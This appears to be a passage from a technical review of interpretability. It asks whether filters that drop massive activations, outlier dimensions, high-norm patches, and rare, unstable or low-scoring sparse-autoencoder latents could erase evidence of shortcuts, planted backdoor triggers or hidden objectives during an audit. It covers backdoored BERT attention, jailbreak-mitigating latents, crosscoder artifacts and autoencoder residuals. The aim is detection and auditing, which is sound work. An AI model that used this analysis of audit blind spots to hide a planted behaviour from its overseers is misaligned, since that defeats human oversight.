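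The massive activations are not perfectly constant. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. This variation is much larger than an ordinary activation and could in principle encode a cue. The results for the mean make this unlikely for any cue that affects many inputs, but they are averages over ordinary text, so a cue that appears in one input in a thousand would barely change them.

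Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why these values carry so little information about the input. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text, so the position matters far more than the word. Before each attention step, the model also rescales each token's vector $h$, which has $d$ entries:

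$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

When one or two entries account for nearly all of the length $\lVert h\rVert$, this division shrinks the others almost to zero. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries of about 0.5, adding one entry of 2,500 makes the others about 78 times smaller after rescaling. Tokens with different meanings therefore enter the attention step as nearly the same vector.

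### Attention sinks and planted triggers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, review more than 200 studies of sinks. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads. Each head computes its own set of attention weights. A common explanation is that these weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant.

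Massive activations help create sinks in existing models, but sinks can form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a rescaling step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. The model also predicted text slightly better. They also report that training can suppress sinks without harming performance. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), removing the rescaling altogether eliminates the outliers but makes models worse or less stable. Giving the model another way to rescale its values, which is the function the outliers serve, avoids this.

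This suggests that an auditor loses little by hiding a genuine sink. The risk is that a tool will mistake other tokens for sinks. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information. A tool that masks every token above some attention threshold checks only for high attention, so it would also hide tokens that attract attention because of their content.

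*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines versions of BERT, an older language model, that were backdoored, meaning trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the text. In these models, attention concentrated on the trigger much more than on other tokens, especially in the top 1% of heads. Clean models showed no such difference, and the backdoored models' attention looked normal when the trigger was absent. A filter that discards attention values above a simple threshold could therefore delete the clearest sign of the backdoor.

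Comparing inputs can help distinguish an ordinary attention sink from a planted trigger, since the sink appears on almost every input and the trigger draws attention only on inputs that contain it. Position alone does not reliably distinguish them. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) links attention sinks near the start of a text to the effectiveness of planted triggers, so an auditor looking for backdoors should not skip the opening tokens by default.

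### Dimensions that carry the answer

Outlier dimensions are a more plausible place for evidence of a shortcut because their values can vary with the task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight small language models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. In each trained model they took the dimension $\rho$ with the highest variance and tried to do the task with that one number:

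$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_\rho$ is the dimension's value for a sentence, $\mu_\rho$ is its average, and $\epsilon$ is a shift chosen on the training data. They reversed the inequality if that worked better.

For GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The rule did much worse for BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). Other outlier dimensions sometimes worked where the largest one failed. On one task, BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension lost only 0.56% of the full model's accuracy.

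Deleting GPT-2's largest outlier dimension as a nuisance would therefore remove a number that nearly gives the answer. But the test is a form of probing, so it doesn't show that the model uses the number. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because training on a two-way task pushes the two groups of sentences apart, and the dimension with the most variance is a natural place to find the gap. A number that encodes the model's answer would look much the same whether the model reached that answer properly or through a shortcut.

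Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, tested whether language models use dimensions with unusually large activations. In the last layer of each of eight models, they found between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Pythia-12b had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. Setting these to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model.

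Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12b predicted 11,116 different tokens across the fragments, up from 7,504. With only those dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times. In most of the models, then, the outlier dimensions push the output towards common words, and the other dimensions counteract this when a rarer word fits the context. Two models, opt-13b and gemma-9b, lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outlier dimensions.

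Guessing common words by default is the closest thing here to a natural shortcut, since it ignores much of the context. But common words are more likely to come next, so the guess is relevant to the task. Macocco and colleagues call it a useful heuristic.

### Bright patches in empty background

The engineer is more likely to encounter high-norm patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found them in several image models and studied them mainly in the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. About 2.4% of its patches had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. The high-norm patches tended to be in uniform background and to closely resemble their neighbours.

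Linear probes recovered less local information from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones. They identified a patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time for high-norm patches and 41.7% for ordinary patches, and they reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately. But a classifier given only one patch recognised the whole image more accurately when that patch was high-norm, with 79.1% against 17.1% on types of aircraft and 69.0% against 65.8% on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

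A knee radiograph has a lot of dark, uniform background, and the hospital tag may well be next to it. A high-norm patch there could put a bright speck in the corner of the attention map even if the model never uses the tag. Register tokens would remove this false alarm. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. In one benchmark, a method that locates objects from the model's features succeeded on 55.4% of images, up from 35.3% without registers.

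Sun, Chen and colleagues dispute the idea that the stored information matters. In four DINOv2 models with registers, they replaced every register's values at every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the input image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. But *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that a probe on a trained register correctly classified 83.1% of ImageNet images. The registers evidently contain much information about the image that the model doesn't need to classify it.

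Jiang and colleagues also traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, to a handful of neurons. Setting these neurons to zero cut its accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, but moving their large values to an extra token outside the image left accuracy at 71.3%. They could also move the large values onto any patch they chose, which erased the model's information about that patch. In a test on about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on the objects, the words caused the original CLIP model to misclassify 50.5% of the images. Moving the large values onto the words reduced this to 7.5%. Here the outliers removed a misleading cue from the computation and carried no trace of it.

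Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, shifted the crop of each image by a single patch. In one CLIP model, attention to ordinary patches moved by 1.3 patch widths on average, while attention to high-norm patches moved by 4.4. An engineer testing for random variation would dismiss this unstable attention as noise, although it reflects a real computation that depends on the whole image. Because it moves so much, a speck over the tag is also weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

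High-norm patches also do not always serve the same function. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that some patches in one DINOv2 model received a lot of attention but had ordinary norms, so a norm filter would miss them. In Swin, which computes attention within small windows, high-norm patches clustered on meaningful parts of the image and preserved pixel detail slightly better than other patches. A norm filter that is safe for DINOv2 might remove a visible tag from Swin's feature map.

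In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms and found latents that mostly describe background and texture. Ablating the five most active latents changed the model's output representation by only 0.31%. These results seem reassuring, but they may describe ordinary patches that happened to rank highest, because the study used the small version of DINOv2, which has no real outliers according to Baxevanakis and colleagues.

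### The missing test

Nobody seems to have planted a shortcut in a model and checked whether massive activations, outlier dimensions or high-norm patches carry signs of it. The backdoor experiments come closest, but they measured attention instead. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) looks for spurious cues patch by patch, but does not validate its scores against known cues and leaves any connection with redundant patches to future work.

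In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher could train one model to rely on the hospital tag and train another on films without the tag. The researcher would then give both models tagged films and replace each extreme value with its average over untagged films. If the first model no longer answered "Grade 2" in response to the tag but still graded other films normally, the replaced value had carried evidence of the shortcut, and a tool that deleted it would have hidden that evidence.

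## Dictionary features dropped as artifacts

A sparse autoencoder turns each activation vector into a short list of active latents, and many tools drop some of those latents before anyone reads the rest. They may drop a latent that fires too often or almost never, that fails to reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder, that a language model explains badly, or that falls outside the groups the tool keeps. These rules all remove noise, but any of them could also remove the only latent that responds to a hospital tag or a planted trigger.

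### How pipelines decide what to drop

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with requests it would normally refuse. The method compares each harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, and looks for latents whose activity on the request's words changes. Before testing any latent, it removes those that change in more than 95% of these pairs, because a change that common more likely comes from the template or style of the dataset. This is a sensible guess, but a latent that registered every jailbreak would also change in nearly every pair, so the rule would remove it before the test that could identify it.

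Researchers often drop rare latents because they have too few examples to judge them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) keep a latent only if it fires on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens of text. It must also still fire on at least 90% of those passages when each is cut down to a short snippet. Together, the two rules excluded an average of 35% of latents in a set of smaller autoencoders and between 51% and 79% in a set of larger ones, with the biggest dictionaries losing the most. The 15-passage minimum is reasonable, since nobody can judge a latent from two examples, but after both filters the results describe only the more common and simpler latents.

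Some filtering happens earlier, while the autoencoder is still training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) treat a latent as dead if it has not activated for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, then train it to account for what the active latents missed. This uses idle capacity, but it may also repurpose a latent that responds to a rare input. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a safer rule, counting a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Most latents that fail this test have collapsed to zero, and the similarities form two well-separated groups, so the exact cut-off hardly matters.

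Clustering can hide latents without deleting any. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to predict what a language model will learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Single latents are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers group latents that tend to fire together. For each example, a latent counts as 1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average of these values. The researchers look for parts of the dataset where a cluster's average score is unusually high or low, and keep a result only if it has the same sign in two random halves of the data.

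This calculation would omit any latent that the clustering left out of every cluster. A latent inside a cluster can also be missed. If only one of a cluster's 50 latents responds to a spurious cue, it can move the cluster's score by at most 0.02. The check on the two halves is lenient, since a result with no real effect passes half the time by chance. A result whose effect is twice its standard error passes about 85% of the time.

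The pipeline did find undesirable patterns, including that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on safety. Its predictions closely matched the changes that training produced across the dataset ($R^2$ of 0.9). A separate search, which started from groups of similar prompts, predicted changes less well ($R^2$ of 0.58) but found rarer behaviours, such as adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Many of those groups covered only about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues note that a purely global analysis may miss such behaviours.

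### Latents that fire on much of the text

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce latents that fire rarely, so dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, look like failures. Their activity seldom suggests a clear meaning, and some developers add a penalty during training to get rid of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues asked whether these latents come from the training procedure or from the language model's own activations.

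Researchers took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations. They then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, almost no dense latents appeared after they removed the dense subspace, while many appeared after they removed the ordinary one. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

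So the density comes from the activations, though this alone doesn't show that the model uses what the dense latents represent.

Many dense latents turned out to be halves of a pair. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. To measure this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\mathrm{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \mathrm{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

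where sim is cosine similarity. Two latents that point in exactly opposite directions have similarities of −1 and −1, which multiply to 1. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An engineer who ablates only one latent of such a pair removes the quantity on some inputs and leaves it intact on the rest, so she may underestimate its effect.

The study sorted the dense latents it could explain into six classes:

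| Class | What the latents follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
| Context | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Entropy | How spread out the model's predictions are | Ablation changes the spread |
| Letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens they most affect share a first letter |
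| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Word type predicts firing fairly well in early layers |
| Principal components | The direction in which activations vary most | Close alignment, though the meaning is unclear |

Context latents carry a real signal that a filter could misjudge. A pair might switch from one latent to the other when a text moves from healthcare to a press conference, but the same pair separates different subjects in another text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which subject the continuation matched. Its judgments were uncertain about 2% to 5% of the time for the best pairs with examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% of the time with examples from other texts. A tool that collects a latent's strongest examples from many documents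 and searches for a common theme would probably find none for these latents.

The entropy latents are the clearest evidence that a model uses something people would take for junk. They lie mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts next. Only 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 aligned notably with those directions, but these made up 40% of the dense latents. The entropy latents fire on no recognisable pattern, and they mostly promote obscure strings that were rare in the model's training data.

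The researchers ablated these latents by holding the activation along their directions constant. Ablating some of them changed the entropy of the model's predictions far more than ablating 50 randomly chosen latents. Ablating one pair made the predictions more concentrated on a few tokens. This effect shrank when the researchers also froze the step that rescales the vector before the final prediction, which suggests the model uses the pair to adjust its confidence through that step. Ablating other latents in the same group had little effect.

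The study explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suggests that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparser features. It did not test any dense latents for shortcuts, though a common shortcut could well be dense. Bhalla and colleagues list heavily formatted answers among the habits that models pick up from preference data, and a latent that tracked formatting might fire on much of a model's output. A training penalty against dense latents would then make that habit harder to find without reducing the model's reliance on it.

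### Latents that fail to recur

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different dictionaries. An obvious filter is to keep only the latents that appear in both. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early research update, describes a test with a tiny language model and dictionaries of six sizes. The test measured the cosine similarity between each latent in a smaller dictionary and its nearest match in a larger one. The values clustered around 1 and 0.3, and the lower group looked almost exactly like matches between random vectors.

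The update speculated that latents in the lower group were dead or came from random noise, but allowed that they might be meaningful and missing from the larger dictionary. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. As the dictionary grew from 256 to 4,096 latents, the share that recurred fell from over 90% to under 25%, so a rule that kept only recurring latents would have discarded most of the latents in the largest dictionaries.

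Gerasimov and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only the initialization differed. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

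| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which they fire | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, and each one had little effect. Because they were less active, the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

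On this evidence, dropping unstable latents seems to do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most across runs, and after brief further training these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals. But during that training some latents drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. More data didn't remove the instability, as about 8% of latents were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

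Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run occupy much the same subspace as those from another, and that this subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the one for stable latents. Comparing latents one by one can miss this overlap, because different sets of directions can span the same subspace.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although those features were just as real. This shows that instability can arise without noise, but not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arose this way.

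A tool could therefore compare subspaces before it discards anything. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly distinguishes latents that match one to one from groups of latents that recur only as a subspace. A recurring subspace would give the engineer a reason to look further, but it would not give her an individual latent with a readable meaning.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was 9.8% for the main type in the study, which keeps a fixed number of latents active at each token, but only 0.3% for one that penalizes total activity. The penalized autoencoder reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%. A latent can therefore fail a recurrence test partly because of the choice of autoencoder, which is unrelated to the language model.

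### Why a rare trigger would look like junk

Suppose a language model has a hidden behaviour triggered by an unusual string that appears once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The string would appear about 100 times in an autoencoder's training set of a billion tokens, or once in roughly 1,200 batches of the size that Gerasimov and colleagues used. A latent that fired only on this string would count as dead for nearly all of training, and the step that repurposes dead latents would keep pushing it to represent something else.

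If the latent survived, a sample of 2 million tokens would have only an 18% chance of containing the string even once, so the rule of 15 examples would exclude the latent. Its explanation would describe a fragment of text, much like the explanations of unstable latents. Deleting the latent would barely affect the model's average performance, because even if the trigger completely changed the next 100 tokens each time it appeared, only one token in 100,000 would change.

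These thresholds are less likely to drop a latent for the hospital tag. If a vision model divides each film into 256 patches and the tag fills one patch on one film in fifty, the latent could fire on one patch in 12,800, about ten times the minimum rate under the 15-example rule.

A latent can also fire on only some occurrences of the thing it seems to represent. To measure this, Tian and colleagues had a language model write passages similar to those on which a latent fires. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fires. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they examined 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

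The new passages were not at fault. Human raters, who didn't know which passages were which, judged 79% of the ones that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of real examples. If a latent for the hospital tag had a sensitivity of 0.2, it would fail to activate on four out of five tagged films, and the engineer might conclude that the tag rarely mattered. On average, sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, which people often use to find more specific latents.

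Small changes in wording can also switch latents off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives one at a time to sentences such as "This is a shovel". The set of active latents changed far more than people would say the meaning had. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for the noun should have stayed active while new ones joined them. Some loss is unavoidable in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active latents, because once that limit is reached, each newly active latent displaces another. A weak latent for a spurious cue could therefore switch off just because the input contained more other content.

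Rare latents are not necessarily unstable. Stable latents also fire rarely, on fewer than one token in 200 on average, and in the artificial data, features with their own directions recurred almost every time. A planted trigger that produced a distinct direction might recur just as reliably if it appeared often enough in the training text, but none of these studies tested this.

### What an explanation score can and cannot filter

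To score a latent, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate it and ask for a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score reflects how often its predictions are right. These scores are convenient for choosing which latents to examine. Tian and colleagues showed their raters only latents that scored at least 0.9, because these are easier for people to judge.

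A low score is weak evidence that a latent is meaningless. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low scores, found that most looked interpretable, and attributed the disagreement mainly to noise in the scoring. Automatic descriptions can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) identifies the single latent that best predicted the label in each of many text datasets, and some of these latents had incorrect descriptions.

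Other winning latents appeared spurious, with no connection to the dataset's subject. A latent that predicts the right answer for an irrelevant reason is a good candidate for a shortcut, but someone who kept only latents whose descriptions suited the task would discard it first. However, a separate classifier made the predictions, so the result doesn't show that the language model relied on these latents.

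A latent can have a high explanation score without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the random versions received similar explanation and reconstruction scores to the trained ones. An auditor could therefore collect a long list of latents with high-scoring explanations from a network that had learned nothing. Even random weights preserve some information about the input token, so a latent that fires on a particular word may be easy to describe.

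This is a strong argument for filtering, and recurrence is a better filter than explanation scores. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable (recurring) latents collapsed, but many latents still got high explanation scores. Keeping only stable latents would have removed most of those false findings.

However, the two filters are not independent checks. Stable latents tend to have higher explanation scores, and GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions. A latent for a peculiar string is therefore likely to fail both filters for the same reason. If an auditor assumed that the filters' errors were independent, she would be too confident that a latent failing both was junk.

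### New latents that were not new

The best case for filtering comes from the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that compares two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for the original model and one for the version with further training. If the original model's direction is almost zero in length, the latent seems to represent something that the further training added. This makes crosscoders attractive for looking for a hidden objective, because the auditor can ignore everything the two models share.

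Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders for comparing two models and found three groups of latents: those shared by both models, those specific to the original model and those specific to the new one. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same groups using a crosscoder with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders were trained with the same kind of penalty, so the replication could have reproduced artifacts of that penalty.

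Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of the pattern to that penalty. For each latent $j$ with activity $f_j$, the L1 crosscoder adds a cost proportional to

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

where the two $d$ terms are the decoder directions for the original and the chat model. This can go wrong in two ways. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the original, shrinking the original's direction to zero may save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The concept then looks new, and its trace in the original ends up in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

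The other problem is that the penalty doesn't favour shared latents. The penalty is the same for one latent with a direction for each model as for two latents that fire together, each with a direction for only one model. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into one latent that looks specific to the original model and another that looks specific to the chat model.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems new and find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits each model's activations:

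$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the original model's activation on input $x_i$. A ratio $\nu_j$ near zero means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstructed and unreconstructed parts of the activation shows which of the two problems occurred.

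They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active on average. It has no penalty on the length of a direction, and splitting a shared concept in two uses up two places instead of one. The table shows how many latents seemed to be new in each fine-tuned model and how many of those the ratio exposed as false:

| Fine-tuned model | Seemingly new, L1 | False, L1 | Seemingly new, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
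|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

An auditor reading the L1 crosscoder's list for Gemma would have spent two-thirds of her time on differences that did not exist. The false latents most affected by both problems also had clearly lower explanation scores, so even a crude readability filter would have removed many of them with little loss.

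Minder and colleagues then tested whether the remaining latents affect behaviour. They added selected latents to the original model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the top-ranked latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the ratio gave a useful ranking but the length of the directions did not.

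Many of the genuine latents had clear meanings, such as a request for harmful instructions or a false statement by the user. About 40% of the BatchTopK latents specific to the chat model fired mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each conversation turn. People often skip these tokens because they contain no words. A display that left them out would hide much of what chat training had changed, and possibly a planted behaviour.

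The corrected method still depends on a cut-off. It counts a latent as new if its two directions differ in length by more than a fixed amount, and 134 latents met this test for Gemma's chat model. But 301 of the top-ranked latents had ratios below 0.2, a strict standard for being specific to the chat model, so the cut-off excluded at least 167 of them.

The medical version of Gemma is closer to what an auditor would face, because narrow training leaves fewer traces than general chat training. Thirteen of its latents met the strict standard, and none passed the cut-off. An auditor who used only the cut-off would have avoided all 235 false findings but would also have found no latents.

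## What dictionaries fail to capture, and audits for hidden objectives

Filters on latents can only remove evidence that a dictionary has captured. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, and no latent represents the part it misses, called the residual. Tools rarely show the residual because it has no examples or descriptions to read. If the only trace of a hospital tag or a hidden objective is in the residual, an auditor could turn off every filter and still not see it.

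### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residuals of 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They call this unexplained part dark matter, and they asked how much of it a linear formula can predict from the activation itself. If $x$ is the activation and $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the residual, they look for the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to $e$, and split the residual in two:

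$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the autoencoder, and often about half.

A linear part this large suggests that the autoencoders leave some groups of directions mostly uncovered. If the model has a direction for a concept but the dictionary has no latent for it, the concept's contribution stays in the residual, and a linear formula can often predict it from how far the activation extends along that direction. Concepts that a larger dictionary would learn should therefore show up mainly in the linear part.

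The results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B fit this account. The table uses the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders with about 60 active latents per token:

| Latents in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| About 1 million | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Limit, if the trend continues | 19% | 6% | 12% |

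A bigger dictionary shrinks the linear part of the reconstruction error but not the nonlinear part. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones, so a bigger dictionary may not help much with the passages the old one reconstructed worst.

Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction, which makes the model worse at predicting text, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual. Each part recovered the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its share. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that it contains concepts anyone could read. An autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were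 about five percentage points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that the dictionary has yet to learn than the linear part does.

That conclusion concerns the bulk of the residual and may not hold for rare cues. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for the hospital tag, which appears on a fraction $p$ of films and adds $d$ to the activation along some direction. Other concepts overlap with that direction and add variation with variance $s^2$, which the dictionary reconstructs correctly. A linear formula that looks only along this direction can't tell the two apart, so its best prediction of the residual is the activation (measured from its average) times

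$$\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{p(1-p)d^2 + s^2}$$

With $p = 1/50$, $d = 3$ and $s = 1$, this is about 0.15, so about 15% of the tag's trace goes into the linear part and the rest goes into the part that looks less like missing concepts. The full formula can use other directions and might capture more of the trace, but the linear part will still contain less of a rarer cue.

### Filtered out or never captured

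An engineer who can paste the tag onto films can work out where its trace goes. She takes the average difference $\Delta$ between the activations with and without the tag. Every activation is the sum of the latents that the tool shows, the latents that it filters out, a constant, and the residual. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{shown}} + \Delta_{\text{filtered}} + \Delta_{\text{residual}}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

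and the three shares add up to 1. If they came to 10%, 30% and 60%, turning off the filter would raise the visible share from 10% to 40%. To see the rest, she would need a different dictionary or a probe.

Testing a filter only on the dictionary's output can understate how many shortcuts an engineer will miss. Suppose a model has 40 shortcuts, the dictionary has latents for 24 of them, and the filter hides 4 of those. The measured erasure rate is 4 in 24, or 17%, but the engineer sees only 20 of the 40 shortcuts.

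Anyone who distrusts a filter can check the raw output for evidence it removed. If the dictionary never captured the evidence, the raw output won't contain it either, and a reader would not notice that it was missing.

### A second dictionary for what is left over

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to make a residual readable. They start with a panel of models that researchers have already studied. All of these models read the same text, and an encoder turns their activations $h_1, \dots, h_k$ at each point into one shared list of latents $z$, which Wu and Che call an atlas. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the shared list:

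$$z = E(h_1, \dots, h_k), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z$$

To audit a new model, they freeze the atlas, run the new model on the same text as the panel, and fit a single linear decoder $D_\star$ that predicts its activations $h_\star$ from $z$. The list $z$ comes entirely from the panel, so $D_\star z$ is a guess at what the new model computes, based on what other models compute when they read the same words. They then train a second sparse autoencoder only on what the guess misses:

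$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z$$

A quirk that the panel lacks should end up in $r_\star$, where it has fewer ordinary latents to compete with.

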